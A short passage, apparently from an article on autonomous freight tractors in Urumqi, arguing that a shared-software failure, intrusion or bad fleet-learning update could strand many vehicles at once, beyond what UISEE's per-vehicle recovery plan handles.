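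A faulty update, an intruder or a bad lesson in fleet learning could affect every AI driver at once. This danger belongs to both vehicle safety and the wider risks of AI, and a score for each vehicle can't capture it. Urumqi already depends on one company's software for more than 90% of its freight transfers. UISEE's maintenance plan calls for remote recovery within minutes and on-site rescue within ten minutes, which would work better for one stranded tractor than for 52 at once.
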